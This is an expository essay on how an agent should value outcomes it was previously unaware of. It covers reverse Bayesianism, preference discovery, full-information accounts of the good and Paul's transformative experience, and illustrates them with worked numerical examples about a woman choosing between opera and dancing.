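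Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they link the two sets of preferences with two further axioms:

- *Invariant risk preferences*: the agent ranks lotteries over old consequences exactly as it did before.
- *Awareness consistency*: if two actions differ only in states that the agent already considered possible, and have the same result in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it did before.

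From these, Karni and Vierø prove that the new utility function extends the old one and that the old states keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Suppose Mara gave Ana's invitation a 0.6 chance of dancing and a 0.4 chance of a novel, a ratio of 3 to 2. If she now gives opera a probability of 0.2, she must divide the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio, so dancing gets 0.48 and the novel gets 0.32. If she later learns that it won't be opera, ordinary Bayesian updating removes opera and scales the other two back up to 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø call their rule reverse Bayesianism because it reverses this process, adding a possibility and scaling the others down. They later showed, in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, that an agent can follow the rule without maximising expected utility.

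The axiom about risk preferences is unnecessary because, as Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) proved in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, it follows from awareness consistency and the expected-utility axioms. Roughly, we can compare two actions that both leave Mara at home in the new states. In every old state, one gives her dancing and the other gives her a novel. Awareness consistency requires her to rank these actions as she used to rank dancing and novels. Since the actions differ only in whether she gets dancing or a novel, she must still rank dancing and novels as she did before. The same argument works for lotteries.

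Ana's invitation used to be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. It is now worth 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2*x*, or 6.72 + 0.2*x*. Mara can sometimes act on this without knowing *x*. If the alternative is a novel for certain, she should accept as long as the utility of opera is above −3.6. She can therefore say yes unless she expects to find opera considerably worse than staying in.

The theory doesn't determine either the 0.2 or the *x*. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this about the probability and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either. In both theories, we can work out the missing probabilities from the agent's preferences. We can work out the utility in the same way, from a comparison like those in the table. This is a good answer for an economist who wants to describe Mara's preferences, but it's less useful to Mara, who is asking what to prefer. The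 theory assumes that her preferences are complete again after the discovery, so it applies to someone who has already decided how opera compares with dancing.

There has been more progress on the missing probability than on the missing utility. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows down the new probabilities. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers someone who repeatedly encounters things, some of them new, and can ask how likely the next one is to be new without being able to name it. The oldest rule he discusses, from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, would give Mara, after nine evenings out, a probability of 1/10 that the tenth will be of a kind she has never met and 4/10 that it will be of a kind she has met four times. Mara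 could use such a rule to judge how often she will meet something new, but she couldn't work out from a count of past surprises how much she would enjoy the next one.

### Which old attitudes to keep

The four axioms apply to the preferences someone has at one time. Mara could wake up tomorrow with completely different preferences without violating the axioms, as long as the new preferences are also consistent. Keeping the old preferences is therefore a separate requirement that needs its own argument.

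In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) develops a theory for agents who, like us, are not aware of every possibility. It requires only consistency and doesn't prescribe what anyone should value. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, reports that the published version of the book extends reverse Bayesianism to preferences as well as beliefs. After an expansion, an agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". After a refinement, it should keep its attitudes to the coarse possibilities it started with, because discovering that its categories were too coarse is no reason to change those attitudes. On this view, Mara should have kept the 6 for the hall.

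Mahtani objects that an agent can't always keep all its old relative probabilities. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be the landlord or a tenant, and Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "the landlord", "a tenant" and "Bob" each get 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep the landlord and "a tenant" equally likely, both stay at 0.5. If you also keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, Bob stays at 0.5, so you must give zero probability to the new possibility that the other tenant is singing.

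Letting "a tenant" become more likely while keeping the landlord level with Bob, at a third each, say, would be a remedy here, but it fails in a second case that Mahtani describes, which has exactly the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge. Steele and Stefánsson's restricted version of the rule, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, allows a sensible answer about the singer, but applied to the coin it would keep heads level with the lion and so push heads below 0.5. They did not design it for cases that combine expansion and refinement like this. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will get both cases right, and that we have to look at the attitudes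 people were already disposed to have towards the new possibility.

Those cases are about probability, but Mara can run into the same trouble with utility. Suppose she believed that the hall put on only concerts, and valued "an evening at the hall" and "a concert" at 5 each. She then learns that it also puts on opera. If opera is worth *x* to her and an evening at the hall has probability *p* of being opera, keeping both numbers requires *px* + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5. For any *p* above 0, *x* must then be 5, so she could only value opera exactly as much as a concert. If she went to the hall for the concerts, she should keep the 5 for concerts and let the hall's value change. For example, if opera is worth 9 and makes up a quarter of the programme, the hall's value rises to 6. But if she went only to meet friends in the interval, she should keep the 5 for the hall, whatever is on stage. Her old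 numbers are the same in both cases, so she has to know why she held them before she can tell which one to keep.

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, accepts Mahtani's objection but defends a more modest principle, that people should not revise an attitude unless what they learn gives them a reason to. If you have studied two racehorses, Speedy and Steady, and then hear that an unknown third horse has entered, you should make room for it, but its entry alone doesn't make Speedy any more likely to beat Steady. If you then think about the race and change your mind, Bradley would count that as a separate, later step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but in his account people first revise what they are aware of and only then extend their beliefs. On this account, Mara would have to decide what has become of "an evening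 at the hall" before asking which numbers carry over.

### Whether a new concept may change old values

Many apparent changes of value are really changes of belief about what something leads to. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) give an example in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which generalises the earlier theory published under the same main title. An injured athlete is considering a painkiller. He thinks it gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that without it he will have to wait until next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he certainly won't compete next month, and he may never compete again.

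Suppose competing next month is worth 10 to him, next year 6 and never 0. Before the discovery, the drug was worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and doing without it was worth 6. If he now thinks next year and never are equally likely with the drug, it's worth 3. He now prefers to do without the drug, although the 10 and the 6 haven't changed. The original theory couldn't describe this, because it assumed that every state the agent considered possible before a discovery stays possible afterwards. The generalised theory allows a discovery to rule some of them out, and the new utility function is still an extension of the old one.

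It is harder to judge whether an agent has done anything wrong when her preferences change but her beliefs about the old outcomes stay the same. Suppose Mara goes to the opera, and afterwards a novel seems as good to her as a 0.8 chance of dancing, when before it seemed as good as a 0.6 chance. The novel's utility has risen from 6 to 8, although she has learned nothing about novels or dancing. Her new preferences satisfy all four axioms, but the change violates invariant risk preferences, and therefore awareness consistency.

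Whether a change in Mara's existing utilities is a mistake depends on how she arrived at it. Dietrich mentions an agent who scores outcomes by rank, giving the worst 1, the next 2 and so on. If Mara did this, home, novel and dancing would start at 1, 2 and 3, with the novel halfway between the other two. Adding opera between the novel and dancing would move dancing up to 4, leaving the novel only a third of the way from home to dancing. This does look like a mistake, since merely making her list longer would lead her to turn down gambles on novels and dancing that she used to accept.

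But Mara might have a better explanation. Perhaps the opera made her realise that she enjoyed dancing for the music and had never much cared for the steps. Bradley can accept this change because it comes from thinking that the discovery prompted. However, nearly any change of values could come from later thinking, so his principle rules out very little once Mara has had time to reflect.

Mara could also deny that any old preference has changed. She might say that dancing used to be just dancing, and now it is dancing while missing the opera, which is a different outcome with its own value. This may be true, but if every discovery turned every old outcome into a new one, there would be no old preferences left to keep. An agent that replaces its whole model of the world may be in this position. Mahtani gives a similar warning about beliefs. In a different debate, Bradley suggests that such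 redescriptions should rest on a general claim about what the agent cares about and help to predict its other choices. If Mara hates missing things, she should also enjoy dancing less on the night of the street festival, and if she doesn't, her redescription fails this test.

Some recent work allows discoveries to change old beliefs more extensively. Under Piermont's rule, evidence completely unrelated to anything the agent had envisaged may change the probabilities of all the old possibilities except those the agent had ruled out. Schipper (2025), in a preliminary note, shows that someone with even slight doubts about their old beliefs may appear to violate reverse Bayesianism when they become aware of something new, and suggests that this may suit experiences that transform a person. Neither result is about utility, but if a discovery can reasonably change everything Mara believed about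 the old possibilities, it would be surprising if it could never reasonably change what she wanted.

Giving up the old preferences, however, leaves more utilities undetermined. With four outcomes, two numbers set the scale. If Mara keeps her old preferences, only the utility of opera is undetermined, and if she doesn't, the novel's is too. For someone who recognised a hundred outcomes before the discovery, keeping the old preferences leaves one utility undetermined, while giving them up leaves ninety-nine. That's a good practical reason to keep an old value until something in particular counts against it.

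## Whether the value is already fixed and only unknown

If Mara keeps her old preferences, the only number she still needs is the utility of opera. XiXiDu assumed that an agent in her position has to assign that number. One reply on LessWrong was that her utility function already gives opera a value, so she doesn't assign it and just hasn't found out what it is.

### The reply and its premises

The reply needs three premises:

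1. Mara's utility function covers everything that could happen, including things she has never thought of.
2. Hearing about opera doesn't change the function, because a function is a mathematical object and exists whether or not anyone knows it.
3. Ignorance of one's own utility function is like any other ignorance, so Mara can give a probability to each value opera might have and take the average.

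If all three are true, XiXiDu's requirement that a consistent agent know how to value any new goal is too strong. Mara can be consistent while unsure what opera is worth to her, just as she can be while unsure whether it will rain on Friday.

The appeal to mathematics doesn't help much, because a function that gives opera a 7 and one that gives it a 20 both exist as mathematical objects, and both fit Mara's old preferences. The reply works only if some fact about Mara already makes one of them hers.

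XiXiDu denied that the value is already fixed. A hunter-gatherer cares about killing animals and becoming chief of his clan. Had he grown up elsewhere, he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. What he wants depends on his circumstances, so XiXiDu argued that we can't say the hunter has wanted to solve mathematical problems all along without knowing it.

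Two of XiXiDu's smaller examples don't support this. Someone who can buy meat at a supermarket has less reason to hunt only because hunting was partly a means of getting meat. Someone who already knows a film doesn't want to watch it, but a single utility function can assign different utilities to seeing a film for the first time and seeing it again, because they are different outcomes.

The mathematician is a better example, though a defender can answer it too. A different childhood would have given the man a different utility function, but that doesn't show that his actual function has a gap. It would also have given him a different language, yet he speaks a particular one now. But to find out what mathematics is worth to him, he would have to study it for years, and on XiXiDu's view, that is the sort of circumstance that makes people want different things. If he ended up loving category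 theory, we couldn't tell whether he had discovered a value he already had or acquired a new one.

### What a trial is worth

A single evening at the opera is less likely to transform Mara. Suppose the reply is right in her case, and she can imagine opera well enough to judge that it's equally likely to be worth 20 or −4. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−4) = 8, and dancing is worth 10, so she should go dancing if she will have this choice only once.

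But she may have the same choice every Friday. Trying opera once gives her 10 − 8 = 2 less in expectation than dancing, and afterwards she knows its true value. If it's 20, she keeps going to the opera, and if it's −4, she goes back to dancing. Each later evening is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 on average instead of 10, so one later evening is enough to make up for the expected loss from the trial.

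The odds needn't be even. If *p* is the probability that opera is worth 20, the trial lowers expected utility by 14 − 24*p*, and each later evening raises it by 10*p*. The trial is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.41 with one later evening, 0.11 with ten, or 0.03 with fifty. Mara can therefore be very unsure of *p* and still know that she ought to go once.

Slow trials are less attractive. If she needed ten years of evenings to find out, with an expected loss of 2 each evening, the trial would be worthwhile only if she had more than four years left afterwards. Category theory is closer to this case than opera is, because it takes longer to try out.

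Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, turns this kind of reasoning into a formal theory. His agent has a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each. When she consumes something, she learns its utility and rules out every function that gives it a different number. Then she uses the remaining functions to choose from tomorrow's menu. She values a choice today as follows:

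value = expected utility today + δ × expected utility of tomorrow's best choice, given what she learns today

If Mara can choose between opera and dancing again tomorrow, going to the opera today is worth 8 + 15δ and dancing today is worth 10 + 10δ, where δ is the weight she gives to tomorrow. She should try opera if δ is greater than 0.4.

In Cooke's example, Alice can commute by bus or by Uber, which has just arrived in her city. She thinks the bus is probably better. In the morning she takes the bus, because she expects to start a new job the next day and walk to work. During the day she learns that she'll be staying in her current job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. She was equally unsure of her tastes all day, but only in the evening did she have a use for what she would learn by trying Uber. An observer might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed. Cooke shows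 that reversals like this can reveal that someone is unsure of her own tastes.

Alice could also learn about Uber indirectly, by trying its competitor Lyft, if she thinks her tastes for the two are correlated. Mara could do the same by listening to a recording of an opera before paying for a ticket.

An agent can follow this theory perfectly and still never learn some of her tastes, because trying a new thing means giving up something else. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) reach the same conclusion from a similar starting point in *Preference Discovery*, and find that impatient people are less likely to learn their tastes. If Mara's δ were 0.3, she would go dancing every Friday, and even if opera were worth 20 to her, she would never find out.

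Cooke assumes that the agent learns the exact utility of a thing by consuming it once. This is a strong assumption. He describes a rival model, by Evan Piermont and two colleagues, in which people who have tried two things learn only which one they prefer. That would be enough for Mara's Fridays, since she only needs to know whether she prefers opera to dancing.

More importantly, consumption in Cooke's model reveals a utility without changing it. Mara's choices can't confirm this. Suppose that opera has no value for her yet, but that her first evening has an even chance of giving her a taste for it worth 20 or a dislike worth −4. If she is happy to acquire the taste, the calculations are the same and so are her choices. A model can therefore predict her behaviour perfectly without showing that the value existed beforehand.

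But whether the opera reveals Mara's values or changes them may affect whether she *should* be happy with the trial. Suppose a pill had an even chance of making her value an evening of counting ceiling tiles at 20. The calculation would be the same, but most people would refuse the pill. If an evening at the opera only reveals what Mara already values, she has no such reason to refuse the ticket.

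### What could make the value a fact

Mara's present preferences can't make opera worth 20 to her today, but a disposition to choose in certain ways if she knew what opera was like might. Opera could then have that value for her before she has heard any, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

Mara could get to know opera in many ways. She might love it if she starts with a short comedy in good company, but hate it if she starts with a five-hour tragedy while she has a cold. We get a single value only if we can say which way of getting to know opera counts.

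Some philosophers have answered that she should know everything. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call this a full-information account. Norlin (1995) explains that full information is imaginative as well as intellectual, so the informed Mara must know the plot and the ticket price and also grasp what an evening at the opera would be like. The informed Mara advises the actual Mara. This resolves the problem of XiXiDu's film, because someone who knows how a film ends may not want to see it again but can still recommend it to a friend.

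Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information accounts to two intuitions. Roughly, what is good for Mara should be able to motivate her, and she can be wrong about what is good for her. These accounts seem to respect both intuitions, since the adviser is Mara herself without her ignorance, but Loeb thinks no single theory can actually respect both.

A passage in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about one attack on full-information accounts, distinguishes two roles the adviser might have. She might track a truth that doesn't depend on her, as a thermometer tracks the temperature, or her response might be what makes opera good for Mara. According to the passage, people who appeal to idealised responses typically mean the second. In that case, saying that opera is "already" worth 20 means only that a fully informed Mara would value it at 20. This is a fact about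 Mara today only if there is one way that a fully informed Mara would respond.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and a life in business. Each would turn us into a different person, with different loves and hates, and we would come to value some of what our chosen life offers. A fully informed adviser would need a bird's-eye view of all these lives to compare them fairly, and Rosati argues that no one could have one.

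David Sobel had raised a similar objection in 1994, when he considered how an adviser might gain first-hand knowledge of many lives. Suppose the informed Mara has to know both what it's like to hear an opera for the first time and what it's like to have loved opera for forty years. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, her later "first" operas won't feel like first operas. If she forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end, she will still compare the lives using some particular set of tastes. Sobel concludes, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

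Suppose that Mara would value an evening of opera at 20 after forty years of opera, but at 4 after forty years of competitive dancing. In both cases she would value an evening at home at 0 and an evening of dancing at 10. If the adviser gives the two lives equal weight, opera is worth 12, which is more than dancing. If the adviser gives the dancer's life three times as much weight, opera is worth 8, which is less. Neither the opera-lover's preferences nor the dancer's determine which weights to use.

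If one Mara says 20 and the other says 4, the adviser has to decide how much each opinion counts. This is true even if, as a defender could say, she can read accurate reports of these lives and doesn't have to live any of them.

A more promising reply is that Friday's choice isn't a choice between lives. Someone who went dancing last week and to the opera the week before can compare the two evenings without a bird's-eye view. This reply works well for Mara, but it's much less help to the hunter-gatherer, who can't get to know category theory without spending years becoming a different sort of person.

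Rosati also questions why the adviser's judgement should carry any authority. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu presents Rosati as arguing that the account can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with her current motivations. Mara might wish to become an opera-lover even though none of her other current desires would lead her to. Beaulieu answers that Mara's ideals are part of her current motivations, so the adviser should consider them. That seems right, but the hunter-gatherer can't have an ideal of becoming a mathematician before he has any idea what mathematics is.

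The objections may show only that full information gives a range of values instead of a single number. If every reasonable way of informing Mara put opera between 7 and 14, it would be a fact that she should prefer opera to her novel, which is worth 6. But there would be no fact about whether she should prefer it to dancing, whose value falls within that range. The LessWrong reply would then be partly true. Where it fails, as with dancing, Mara couldn't treat her ignorance as ordinary uncertainty, because there would be no right answer.

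### Pricing what she can't describe

Mara can put probabilities on 20 and −4 only because her friend has told her about opera. Cooke's theory also starts with a list of everything the agent might consume, so it can't describe her before that conversation. Even before it, Mara could have suspected that there were things she had never heard of, and looked forward to them or dreaded them.

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; journal version 2017), Karni and Vierø developed a theory of such an agent. In their earlier theory, the agent always behaved as if its list of possible outcomes were complete. Here they add a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", for whatever the agent can't currently describe, which may turn out to be one thing, many things, or nothing. The agent assigns a utility to the catch-all and a probability to discovering something of this kind.

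They illustrate it with two drugs for the same condition. People have taken the old drug for years without any surprises. The new one did better in trials, but it might have side effects that no one has thought of. Suppose a patient gives success a utility of 10 and failure a utility of 0, and judges the chances as follows:

| | Success | Failure | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
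| New drug | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The old drug is worth 7. The new drug is worth 8 + 0.1*x*, where *x* is the utility of the catch-all, so the patient should take the new drug if *x* is above −10. If *x* is −20, the new drug is worth 6 and she should take the old one, though she would still bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that an agent who believed success and failure were the only possibilities wouldn't make both choices, so an observer can take them together as evidence that the patient suspects there is something she hasn't thought of.

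We can find Mara's number for the catch-all in a similar way. Before she hears of opera, suppose she is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 0.9 chance of dancing and a 0.1 chance of something indescribable
- a 0.96 chance of dancing and a 0.04 chance of an evening at home

The first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1*x* and the second is worth 9.6, so *x*, the value she gives the indescribable, is 6, the same as a novel.

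Karni and Vierø wouldn't allow the first lottery as it stands, because if nothing new ever turns up, nobody can give Mara the thing that no one has thought of. They do allow a promise to deliver whatever turns up, on condition that something does. Suppose a club has dancing every Friday unless the organisers come up with something completely new. One ticket admits Mara to whatever is on. With the other, she also gets dancing on an ordinary Friday, but if there's something new, she has a 0.6 chance of dancing elsewhere and otherwise goes home. The tickets differ only when there's something new, so if she is indifferent between them, *x* is again 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she thinks there's a 0.1 chance of something new, both tickets are worth 9.6.

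Karni and Vierø object to adding "none of the above" to the list of outcomes in an ordinary theory and treating it like any other outcome, because this would assume that there is something to discover and that the agent can imagine getting it for certain. The theory would also be unable to represent how likely the agent thinks a discovery is, or how that probability changes after one is made.

When Mara learns about opera, the catch-all divides into opera and a narrower "none of the above". She may then expect fewer surprises or more of them. As explorers mapped the Earth, they had less of it left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA made biologists aware of how much they didn't know. The theory allows her to give opera a utility of 20 or −4, even though she gave the catch-all 6.

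### A forecast or an attitude

If the LessWrong reply is right, the 6 should be a forecast, the average of the values that Mara's utility function already gives to things she hasn't heard of. But Karni and Vierø describe the utility of the catch-all as an attitude, which reflects whether the unknown frightens or excites her. That attitude can put the 6 above or below the forecast. Mara might expect the unknown to be worth only 2 and value it at 6 because she loves surprises, or expect it to be worth 10 and value it at 6 because they make her nervous.

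One way to tell whether the value Mara gives an unknown discovery is a forecast or only excitement about surprises is to see how it changes with evidence. Suppose her last four discoveries turned out to be worth 9, 7, 12 and −4, an average of 6, and she values the next one at 6. It turns out to be worth −14, which lowers the average to 2. She should now value the unknown at 2 if she was simply using the average as a forecast, but she could reasonably stay at 6 if that number only reflected her excitement.

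*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to agents who expect to make discoveries over a long time. With two actions and one known outcome, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. A standard model that also starts with 4 would have 16 after two periods and 64 after three. To keep the model manageable, Vierø adds an axiom called "Unknowns are Unknowns", which requires the agent to assign the same value to everything it can't yet describe, no matter when it might discover it. The agent knows that it will probably value particular discoveries differently once it has made them, but it doesn't expect its current value to be too high or too low.

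Vierø says we can interpret the number as the expected value of things the agent hasn't discovered, which makes it look like a forecast. But another axiom requires the number to stay the same whatever the agent discovers. Mara would have to keep her 6 after the −14, and after any number of further disappointments. Vierø acknowledges that this is perhaps her most controversial axiom. She argues that the agent knows nothing about how the values of unknown things are distributed, and that drawing one bad value doesn't use it up, so the next discovery could be just as bad.

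That defence is unconvincing if the 6 is a forecast. If you draw balls from an urn whose contents you don't know, and put each one back, you still learn what is in it. The less you knew at the start, the more you should learn from each draw. The axiom makes more sense if the 6 is an attitude, since someone can go on liking surprises after several bad ones.

Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, show how such an attitude could show up in choices. An oil trader thinks she understands a horse race but knows that she doesn't understand the oil market. She would rather get $100 if the horse wins than if a certain oil investment pays more than $1.1 million. She would also rather get $100 if the horse loses than if the investment *doesn't* pay that much. No probabilities can explain both preferences, because the first implies that the horse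 is more likely to win than the investment is to pay that much, and the second implies that it's less likely. Walker and Dietz explain them by what they call ignorance aversion, a dislike of options one doesn't understand.

In their theory, this dislike lowers the price of an option below its forecast value. Suppose Mara would pay $8, the average payoff, for a coin toss that gives her $16 or nothing. She thinks a mystery evening is also equally likely to be worth $16 or nothing to her, but because she doesn't understand what it involves, she averages the square roots of the two amounts and squares the result. The average of 4 and 0 is 2, so she will pay only $4. Her forecast is the same for the evening and the coin toss, so the $4 difference is due to ignorance aversion.

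Assigning a single utility to everything unknown is also implausible. Mara would surely feel differently about an indescribable surprise at a theatre than about one at a dentist's. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, therefore lets the utility of the unknown depend on what the agent does and on how things turn out. In her example, someone considers two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. She expects any unheard-of side effect to be good if it comes from the first and bad if it comes from the second, so she prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine but prefers no vaccine to the second. An observer who treats the two as the same vaccine will think her preferences contradict each other and wrongly conclude that she is irrational.

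Vierø proposes testing this with two options that have the same known result in every situation except one, where each leads to something unknown. If the agent prefers one option to the other, she must be distinguishing between unknowns. The test can't show how many kinds she distinguishes, because a middling unknown is exactly as good to her as some lottery over the best and worst ones. Vierø adds that the agent's evaluations may change after the discovery, since what she expected to be terrible might turn out to be a minor inconvenience.

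If Mara's number for theatres is higher than her number for dentists because past evenings at the theatre have gone well, it's at least partly a forecast, and she could use that part as a first estimate for opera. But once her friend has explained what opera is, she should leave out whatever she added because she enjoys surprises. If she expected the unknown to be worth 2 and added 4 for the surprise, the catch-all gives her a first estimate of 2 for opera.

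### Valuing novelty itself

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion made a simpler suggestion, to assign value directly to novelty and variety. Anyone who already values these has a reason to want new things. The hunter-gatherer could value category theory because it's unlike anything he has done before.

XiXiDu replied that this was far too vague. A computer can turn the digits of a number like π into a musical score, or generate endless new tunes from simple rules, and most of the results are worthless. An agent that valued novelty and variety for their own sake would have to value random noise. To prefer an opera to a random string of notes, it must value something about the opera besides its novelty.

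The other participant answered that noise soon becomes monotonous, that people get bored, and that novelty was only one value among several, including good music. Whether the first point is right depends on how we measure novelty. There are about 3.8 × 10²¹ sequences of twenty notes drawn from the twelve notes of the scale. If every sequence that Mara hasn't heard counts as fully new, she could listen to random notes for the rest of her life and get the full value of novelty each time. But to a listener, one random sequence sounds much like another after a few minutes. Some measures of interest, such as how much a learner improves at compressing what it perceives, give pure noise no value.

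Suppose, then, that Mara counts novelty by kinds of experience. The first experience of a kind is worth an extra 3, and this bonus halves with each further experience of that kind. She can never get more than 6 from the novelty of random noise, however much of it she hears, so she has no reason to listen to it forever. This answers the objection about noise, but only because Mara has sorted her experiences into kinds that matter to her.

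The novelty bonus doesn't tell her what opera is worth, because she gets the same 3 from any new experience, including an hour of static or a root canal. It does give her more reason to try opera. If opera is worth *y* apart from its novelty, the first evening is worth *y* + 3. With *y* equally likely to be 20 or −4, that evening has an expected value of 8 + 3 = 11, which is more than dancing is worth, so she should take Friday's ticket even if she can never go again. By the tenth evening the bonus is less than 0.01, and whether she should still be going depends almost entirely on *y*.

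## Estimating the value by introspection

Now that her friend has explained what opera is, Mara can imagine an evening at the opera and see how she feels about it. XiXiDu thought this kind of introspection was too naive to settle what a new goal is worth. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some new experiences, introspection can't give a rational estimate at all.

### Imagining and remembering

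To estimate opera's value by introspection, Mara pictures an evening there, notices how she reacts, and places opera among the outcomes she already knows. If the evening seems exactly as attractive as a 0.8 chance of dancing, she assigns opera a utility of 8.

Any of these steps can go wrong. She may picture a two-hour comedy and get a five-hour tragedy. She may imagine the opera after a bad day at work, when nothing appeals to her. And a strong reaction doesn't guarantee high utility, because someone can find the thought of opera more thrilling than the thought of dancing and still prefer to dance.

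Once Mara has been to the opera, she can remember the evening instead of imagining it, though she still has to notice her reaction and make the comparison. Before she goes, she can base her guess on singers, stories and theatres she knows. The hunter-gatherer has less relevant experience to draw on. If he tries to imagine category theory, he may picture only someone drawing arrows in the sand, and he can't learn from that image what it's like to understand a proof.

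### Paul's argument

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made the problem famous. Her main example, which Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, discusses at length, is someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When people choose in this way, the value of an outcome depends on what it would be like for them to live through it.
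2. For some experiences, nobody can know what they are like without having had them.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like has no rational basis for giving it a value, even an approximate one.
4. Without a value for each important outcome, nobody can work out which option has the highest expected utility.
5. So nobody can rationally choose such an experience, or rationally refuse it, on the basis of what it would be like.

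Paul supports the second and third premises with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. A scientist knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what it's like to see red, which nothing in her earlier experience could have taught her. Paul adds that she also can't know beforehand whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. She might guess correctly, but that wouldn't make her guess a rational estimate. Paul thinks people who have never had a child are in the same position.

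Decision theorists have rules for people who can't judge probabilities, but Paul argues that these don't help when they can't judge values either. Under the maximin rule, for example, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner can use it to order a steak instead of an unusual seafood dish, because she has had bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, can't use the rule because she doesn't know how bad the worst outcome would be. Paul argues that labelling the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't solve the problem, since she would still have to know how delicious or how disgusting they would be.

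The conclusion applies only to choices that people base on what an experience would be like. If the Australian tourist board paid visitors a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could rationally try it for the money.

The argument also assumes that a utility is something psychologically real, such as the strength of a desire, that people can consult before they choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof instead derives utilities from preferences. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, calls this view "preference-first" and points out that Paul's argument doesn't apply to it, because on this view decision theory only requires that preferences be consistent with one another. He thinks decision theory should also help people deliberate, and that Paul's argument seriously challenges this role. Mara needs this help because she has no preference about opera yet.

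### Experiences that teach and experiences that change people

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people what it is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. She calls it personally transformative if it changes who they are, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite teaches people something but hardly ever changes them, whereas having a child usually does both. One night at the opera would probably only teach Mara something, but ten years of category theory would probably change the hunter-gatherer too.

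If an experience only teaches, the person's preferences stay the same and they lack only information about what would satisfy them. But when it also changes their preferences, even complete information wouldn't settle whether to go by the old ones or the new ones. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) insists that we can't separate the learning from the change in preferences in life-defining choices, because what people learn is so profound that it changes them. But her argument is also supposed to apply to Vegemite, so we can ask whether it works when nobody's preferences change.

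### Whether value depends on what an experience is like

The first premise is open to question. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, asks what makes an experience valuable to someone on Paul's view. If it is valuable because the person likes it, Mara only needs to know how much she would like opera to know its value, not what opera is like. If some qualities make an experience valuable whether or not she likes them, we need to know which ones. Paul often mentions intensity, but Bykvist points out that the best wine isn't the one with the most intense acidity, sweetness and tannins.

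Bykvist also imagines a man who learns from a crystal ball exactly how happy he would be as a parent, how his career would go and how happy the child would be. The man says he still can't judge the outcome, because he doesn't know its exact texture. Bykvist calls him a "texture fetishist". Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) had already discussed this figure in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, where they attribute Paul's surprising conclusion to her particular understanding of transformative experience.

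Paul replies that it's reasonable to care about texture when a choice involves giving up something important. A woman who might sacrifice a thriving career for a child wants to understand what she would get in return. Reading a picture book to a child you love as your own is also different from reading it to someone else's child, and Paul thinks people can't know how they will respond to such things until they do them.

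This explains why someone might want more than a forecast of her own reactions, but it doesn't show that she can't have the forecast, which is what Mara needs. If she knew that after a few visits she would be indifferent between opera and a 0.8 chance of dancing, she would have good grounds for assigning opera an 8, however little she knew about what the evening would be like.

### Partial knowledge

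The second premise is true if "knowing what an experience is like" means knowing it completely. But *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that such knowledge comes in degrees, and that some versions of Paul's argument may therefore use the phrase in two senses. Mara can't know exactly what the opera is like before she goes, but she may still know enough to give it a rough value.

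Similar experiences are one source of partial knowledge. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, note that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, like soy sauce or anchovies, so someone who has hated all such foods can expect to hate Vegemite. Likewise, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about how much he would value being a parent.

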